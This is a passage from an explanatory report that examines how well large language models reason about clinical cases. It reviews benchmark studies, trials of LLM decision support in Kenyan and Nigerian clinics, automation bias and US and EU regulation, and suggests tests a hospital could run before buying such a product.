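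A model that calculated 3.3 and correctly judged the risk to be high would still lose points if it didn't name a guideline. The prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case, and few doctors would cite a source in reply. Every model scored higher for applying a rule than for stating it with its source, so the models must often have used rules without attributing them. The score of 0.236 therefore partly measures how readily a model cites sources without being asked.

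The low score for next steps has a similar weakness, because an interpretation need not include advice. When Zhao and colleagues asked two of the models for more detail, their responses got longer and their scores rose. The calculation score is harder to excuse, because an interpretation that overlooks a high FIB-4 index has missed something important about the patient, even if no one asked for a calculation.

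Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the low scores. Every model answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines correctly, although those questions named the guideline. As in the drug and dose tests, the models did much better when the question pointed to the relevant fact than when they had to recall it unprompted. Zhao and colleagues did not test physicians, so the scores don't show whether doctors would notice more than the models did.

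The safety score measures only how rarely a response contained errors from a prepared list, such as changing a reported value or misusing a threshold. A vague response can avoid most of these errors without helping the patient, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the score does not show that responses would be safe in clinical use.

### What each position can explain

Sceptics can explain much of the diagnostic success as retrieval. A rare disease with distinctive findings may be easier to match to a description than a common one with vague symptoms, and an LLM has read more descriptions than any doctor. Retrieval is also consistent with the weak early lists, because a patient's first few symptoms resemble many diseases. It is harder to explain MAI-DxO's results this way, because the system had to choose its own questions about cases published after its model was trained. Kambhampati could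 reply that published cases also describe how doctors investigate, so the model could imitate their investigations too. But this kind of retrieval would be much more flexible than looking up a similar patient. The results also make it hard to argue that LLMs have no usable way of combining clinical facts.

Those who credit LLMs with real inference can cite the same new cases, but a correct diagnosis does not show that a model considered everything relevant. Doctors may not have considered everything either. If people also rely mainly on pattern matching, as Studdiford and Lupyan argue, experienced physicians should often recognise a disease without being able to list all the alternatives or state the rule behind their judgement. Giving physicians Zhao and colleagues' laboratory reports, with the same prompts and scoring, would test that prediction.

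Researchers could test the models by changing the gatekeeper's answers. In the hand sanitiser case, the patient could deny drinking sanitiser, and his tests could show normal acetone and a higher level of antibiotic in his blood. Antibiotic toxicity would then be the better diagnosis, although the opening description would be the same. A system that weighs the findings should change both its diagnosis and the questions it asks.

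## What the evidence means for clinical use

Whether a system reasons or matches patterns matters to a hospital mainly when patients differ from those the system was tested on. If it matches patterns, good test results are evidence only about similar cases, whereas a system that applies the right rule should also succeed with unusual patients the rule covers. A hospital can't determine which of these a system does, but it can measure how often the system is wrong and use an ordinary program to apply some of the rules.

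### How much a clean test proves

If a system makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen patients, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.3 per cent for 1,000 patients. But if one patient in 500 has a dangerous combination, such as severe kidney disease and a metformin prescription, a system that got all of these patients and no others wrong would have an error rate of 0.2 per cent, which is below that limit. About one in seven random samples of 1,000 patients would include nobody with the combination, and the system would get a perfect score on those samples.

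A hospital can test how a system handles rare combinations of patient facts by choosing those cases deliberately. If the system makes no mistakes on 100 patients with a given combination, its error rate for that group is probably below 3 per cent. Each case also needs to be paired with one that differs in a single fact and has a different right answer. For the combinations it covers, such a test is as useful as knowing how the system works. For combinations that nobody thought to test, it would still help to know that the system follows a rule.

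### Letting a program apply the rule

When doctors have written a rule down, the model can read the record and fill in a form, and a conventional program can apply the rule to the form. For example, the record of the 68-year-old woman on metformin might contain a letter from last year with an eGFR of 48 and a laboratory result from this week with an eGFR of 25.

| Step | Who does it | Correct result | Possible error |
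|---|---|---|---|
| Find the current eGFR | Model | 25 | Copies 48 from the old letter |
| List her drugs | Model | Metformin, 1,000 mg twice a day | Misses metformin in a combination tablet |
| Apply the limit | Program | 25 is below 30, so unsafe | None, if the code is correct |
| Respond to the warning | Clinician | Changes the prescription | Dismisses the warning |

The program removes only one source of error. A hospital can remove another by taking the eGFR directly from the laboratory database and using the model only for free text. The rule may also be unsuitable for some patients, because the eGFR lags behind a sudden loss of kidney function and a patient can be in danger while it is still above 30.

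A warning is more reliable than the absence of one, because the program needs only one correctly extracted unsafe drug to show that a prescription is unsafe. It can rule out unsafe drugs only if it has the complete list of drugs on the prescription, and it can't detect a drug that the model missed.

The designer also has to decide how the program handles missing values. In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) used a rule program that treats an absent fact as unknown instead of false. They note that this doesn't change the result for a rule that requires all its conditions, because the rule doesn't fire in either case. A patient with no recorded eGFR would therefore get no warning, just like a patient with healthy kidneys. The program needs a third output, "unable to determine". This would also stop the model from filling in a plausible value, which models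 often did with clinical scores.

### Cochrane's rules for judging trials

The largest direct comparison of this design with a model's own verdicts comes from medical research. Before reviewers combine the results of several clinical trials, they judge whether flaws in each trial could have distorted its results. Cochrane, which produces such reviews, has a tool for this with 22 questions in five domains. One question is whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Fixed rules turn the answers in each domain into a proposed verdict of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

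In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer the questions and give a verdict for each domain. They then applied Cochrane's rules to the models' answers to get a second set of verdicts, and compared both sets with those of expert reviewers. The table gives the percentage that matched.

| Model | Rules applied to the model's answers | Model's direct verdict |
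|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69 | 64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66 | 61 |
| Qwen3 32B | 58 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 37 |
| GPT 5.1 | 55 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51 | 51 |

The rules helped six of the eight models, and three of the open models gained more than 20 points. Those three had often answered the questions well enough to support a better verdict than the one they gave. But even after the program applied the rules exactly, the best model disagreed with the experts on 29 per cent of verdicts. These disagreements must come from the model's answers or from the experts, who can depart from the rules' verdict.

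Although GPT 5.1 tied overall, the effect of the rules differed greatly between domains. In the randomisation domain, they raised its accuracy from 54 to 65 per cent, although the paper's text reverses these two figures. In the second domain, which has more complicated rules, they lowered it from 65 to 46 per cent. One wrong answer can make a strict rule produce the wrong verdict, so a hospital should test each rule separately.

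Another count in the paper seems to contradict the table. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it lists 635 cases where only the direct verdict was right and 170 where only the rules were right, which would make the direct verdict much more accurate. That count is probably the mistaken one, because it implies that the two verdicts differed in at least 29 per cent of cases, while the paper reports elsewhere that they agreed in 88 per cent. The table's comparison does not conflict with the agreement figures, but the contradiction is still a reason to wait for someone to repeat the analysis.

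Huang and colleagues emphasise what they call a catastrophic compounding of errors, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was fully consistent with the rules in only 45 per cent of assessments. Most of this follows from the strict scoring. Its verdicts matched its own answers in 95, 58, 88, 97 and 99 per cent of cases in the five domains. If mismatches were independent, all five would match in

0.95 × 0.58 × 0.88 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.47

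The measured figure for all five domains was also 47 per cent, so the errors accumulated but did not make one another more likely. The second domain, at 58 per cent, accounts for most of the loss.

Some of Cochrane's questions apply only if an earlier answer makes them relevant. Hospital decision support software has many similar rules, such as asking about pregnancy only if the patient could be pregnant. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 98.9 per cent of the time about whether such a question applied, but Llama 3.3 70B was right only 68.2 per cent of the time. A program could remove this kind of error too by choosing which questions to ask.

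### Where explicit rules stop helping

Sadowski and Chudziak tested the division of labour on legal evidence, scientific abstracts and eligibility for clinical trials, with 11 models and 94 test items per task. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

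F1 averaged 79.8 per cent when a program applied the rules, 75.2 per cent when the models saw a few worked examples and answered directly, and 70.1 per cent when they extracted the facts but drew the conclusion themselves.

The new design raised accuracy over direct answers only from 78.4 to 80.0 per cent. It mostly produced more "yes" answers, which raised recall from 69 to 85 per cent and lowered precision from 85 to 79. Whether that helps patients depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For a drug warning, more false alarms may be acceptable if fewer dangers are missed, but a false "yes" on trial eligibility could put a patient into the wrong trial.

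The program appeared to help most in the eligibility task, with an F1 of about 74 per cent, compared with 55 when the model drew the conclusion. But the rule for this task contained almost no logic. The model judged whether a statement followed from the trial's criteria, and the program passed that judgement on. The gap therefore shows that the models did worse when they had to decide a second time. The model still did the difficult part of reading the eligibility criteria, so the result isn't evidence that a program could do it.

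The design achieved an F1 of only 14.5 per cent when diagnosing upper respiratory infections from symptoms, compared with 97.9 per cent for models that saw a few examples. The same symptoms can fit several diseases, so no list of criteria can determine the diagnosis. Explicit rules suit dose limits, clinical scores and eligibility criteria, but most diagnosis also requires weighing probabilities.

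### Training a model on the rule

A developer can instead train the model to apply a rule itself. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Training and Evaluation of Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, did this for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The Sepsis-3 definition uses the SOFA score, which gives 0 to 4 points for the failure of each of six organ systems:

sepsis ⇔ suspected infection ∧ (later SOFA − current SOFA ≥ 2)

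Researchers turned the records of intensive care patients into 15,000 worked examples and trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on them. In one example, a 75-year-old man with a suspected infection has a total score of 5. His kidney score is about to rise from 0 to 4, bringing the total to 9, so the rule predicts sepsis.

On new patients, the trained model carried out each step of the rule correctly at least 96 per cent of the time. An untrained Llama model almost nine times its size, with the definition and one example in its prompt, got between 30 and 89 per cent of the steps for the current score right. The trained model also learned invented exceptions. For instance, if the 75-year-old had chronic kidney disease, it had to ignore his kidney points, so his total no longer rose and the prediction changed to no sepsis. The model calculated the totals correctly in every test case,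 including those with related diagnosis codes it had not seen in training.

This is good evidence that an LLM can learn to apply a medical rule reliably to new patients. It is a weaker argument for using an LLM, because the researchers' own program had calculated all the correct scores. Training would be more useful if the model could learn from doctors' corrections the exceptions that nobody had written down as rules. Staniek and colleagues leave this to future work.

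Predicting sepsis a day ahead was much harder, because the model first had to forecast the measurements. It identified only 26 per cent of the patients who went on to meet the definition, or 39 per cent with help from a separate forecasting network. The F1 scores were 25 and 31 per cent. The better version classified 89 per cent of all patients correctly, but only 7 per cent of them developed sepsis, so a program that always predicted "no sepsis" would have been correct for about 93 per cent. As with the wide tables of measurements, the difficulty was more in statistical estimation than in logic.

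### Do clinicians make better decisions with advice?

Hospitals usually plan to have a clinician check the model's recommendations. The largest randomised trial of this arrangement took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. The software read each record as the officer filled it in and displayed its advice automatically.

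Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with advice and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with advice, but the difference was not significant. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with advice and 401 to the other. The data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large effect is unlikely.

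Experts who read 2,000 of the records preferred those written with advice, and the odds that they judged a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high for those records. The headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) is based on these ratings, but the trial found no clear difference in antibiotic use for fever or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, had studied an almost identical tool over 39,849 visits to the same network of clinics. According to Agweyu and colleagues, that study found better records and fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. Several of the researchers on that study work for OpenAI, which makes the model, or for the company that runs the clinics.

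A study in Nigeria suggests why experts who read records may be too optimistic. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers wrote a plan for each of 660 patient visits, then revised it after reading an LLM's advice. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient and, for most visits, later compared the two plans without being told which was which.

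The physicians found errors in 64 per cent of the original plans, and the advice barely changed that. The share of plans omitting a necessary drug fell from 38 per cent by only 2.5 percentage points. Academic doctors then reviewed the notes of 59 patients, chosen because the treating physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or seen a large change after the advice. The academics judged that the advice reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 points. For the same patients, the treating physicians saw a drop of 4 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The academics may have understood its long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have known which patients would not keep up the treatment.

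Laboratory tests gave a more objective check. After reading the advice, the health workers added 27 anaemia tests, and only one was positive. About 11 per cent of patients in the study's broad screening had anaemia, so testing symptomatic patients at random should have found about three cases, though the difference could be chance. The advice also led the health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case the advice was to confirm malaria with a test before treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

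### Do they catch wrong advice?

Abaluck and colleagues also compared each recommendation with the treating physician's plan. The shares below depend on GPT-5's classification of the recommendations. "Towards" means that following the recommendation would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's.

| Type of recommendation | Followed when it led towards the physician's plan, % | Followed when it led away, % |
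|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52 | 35 |
| Laboratory tests | 48 | 45 |
| Care advice | 34 | 11 |
| All recommendations | 37 | 34 |

The researchers conclude that health workers were, overall, only slightly better than chance at following good advice. The workers were clearly more selective about prescriptions and care advice than about tests, where they followed good and bad recommendations almost equally often. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5 per cent of visits, but the software required them to document any error they reported, which may have discouraged reporting.

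The model was also given incomplete notes, but better notes would solve only part of the problem. Adding the physician's description of the patient's symptoms and examination improved its recommendations on tests, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that departed from the physician's plan.

In Kenya, clinicians more often failed to use good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software raised its most serious alert. They rated 92 per cent of the advice safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians fully followed the advice in 20 per cent of cases, and the experts judged 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Because 82 pieces of advice were rated neutral or worse, at least 634 of the unjustified responses came after sound advice. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*, an earlier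 evaluation, found that the guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99 per cent of 1,469 records, yet clinicians changed nothing in 62 per cent. Some of those clinicians may already have been doing what the guidance recommended.

Advice can help much more when the user knows little. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with an LLM chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. On one case, the scores were 85 per cent with the LLM and 0 per cent without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which access to an LLM raised the median score only from 74 to 76 per cent, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The students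 probably gained more because they had more to learn from the model and were more willing to accept its answers.

That readiness is dangerous when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones, which shows that experience offers only partial protection. The experiment does not show how often an LLM would mislead radiologists in practice, because the researchers invented the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong.

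A hospital can combine these effects in one formula. Let a be the share of advice that is right, r the clinicians' accuracy when it is right, and w their accuracy when it is wrong:

accuracy with advice = a × r + (1 − a) × w

If 70 per cent of suggestions were right, as in the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists would average about 62 per cent accuracy and the very experienced ones about 71 per cent. The advice helps only if the same clinicians are more accurate with it than without it. A model's accuracy, however impressive on difficult diagnostic cases, is only the share of its suggestions that are right, so it can't show whether the advice helps.

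### What the law asks for

American law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images, and it must support health professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients does not qualify. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendations. In its 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the Food and Drug Administration recommended that developers describe the software's logic and supporting data in plain language and point out missing or unexpected patient data. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but the law still makes independent review a condition of the exemption.

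A program that applies the metformin rule can meet this condition easily, because a doctor can see the eGFR, the limit and the comparison. An LLM's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, so the doctor has to check whether the facts and guidelines it cites support the recommendation. Correct quotations are not enough to show that they do. In another part of their study, Huang and colleagues asked models to quote the evidence for their verdicts on trials. When a model quoted nearly the same text as the experts, its verdict was still wrong in 19 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

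The European Union's AI Act classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The design must also allow overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency the radiologists showed to rely too much on a machine's output. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to triage systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital's contract should therefore name the date by which the supplier will comply.

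Both laws focus on what people can check rather than on whether a system reasons, which makes sense while researchers still disagree about the mechanism. But the trials show that clinicians who can review advice may still accept bad advice or ignore good advice, so a right of review is no substitute for measuring what clinicians do.

### Loosening oversight in stages

Utah has approved a pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne treatment, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Oversight loosens in stages.

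A hospital could do the same for other tasks. Doctors might approve every decision at first, then check only a sample once enough evidence had built up. The first stage has to be long enough, because even after 100 decisions without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be 3 per cent. Tasks where a mistake could kill someone need far more than 100 decisions. A sample may also miss rare problems unless the reviewers deliberately include unusual patients, such as those who are pregnant or take several other drugs.

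Doctors who see the system's choice before approving it may be inclined to agree with it, as the radiologists were. A hospital could reduce this risk by having doctors choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the system's choice.

### Checks a buyer could demand

A hospital should test the product on its own records, with their abbreviations, units and mix of patients. A result from one network may not hold in another. The Kenyan clinics, for example, already had regular audits and peer review, which Agweyu and colleagues suggest may have left less room for improvement. The reviewers should include clinicians who saw the patients, because the Nigerian study shows that people who read only the notes can reach a different conclusion. The hospital also needs to compare how its staff perform with and without the product, including in simulated cases where the advice is deliberately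 wrong.

The test should remove items from complete records so that the remaining facts still determine the answer in half the cases but not in the other half. The supplier should report how often the product abstains in each half. For products that use a program to apply rules, the hospital should check that a missing value produces "unable to determine" rather than no output.

The model should receive evidence in the order it would arrive on the ward. The hospital can stop each record at several points, ask the model for a decision, and then add the next result. Some added results, such as a pulse that rises to a dangerous level, should change the correct decision, and others should not. This order also excludes discharge summaries and other documents that doctors wrote after the outcome.

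Finally, the supplier should run every test with the model version, instructions, databases and calculators that staff will use. A model that can't classify a wide table alone may do well with code, and one that scores well with a drug database may fail when the connection breaks, so the hospital should also test what happens when a tool is unavailable. The tests should be repeated for each update, because newer models may behave differently. Agweyu and colleagues, who tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, describe their results as a benchmark for one moment for this reason. The contract should therefore give the hospital notice of each update and time to repeat the tests before it reaches patients.
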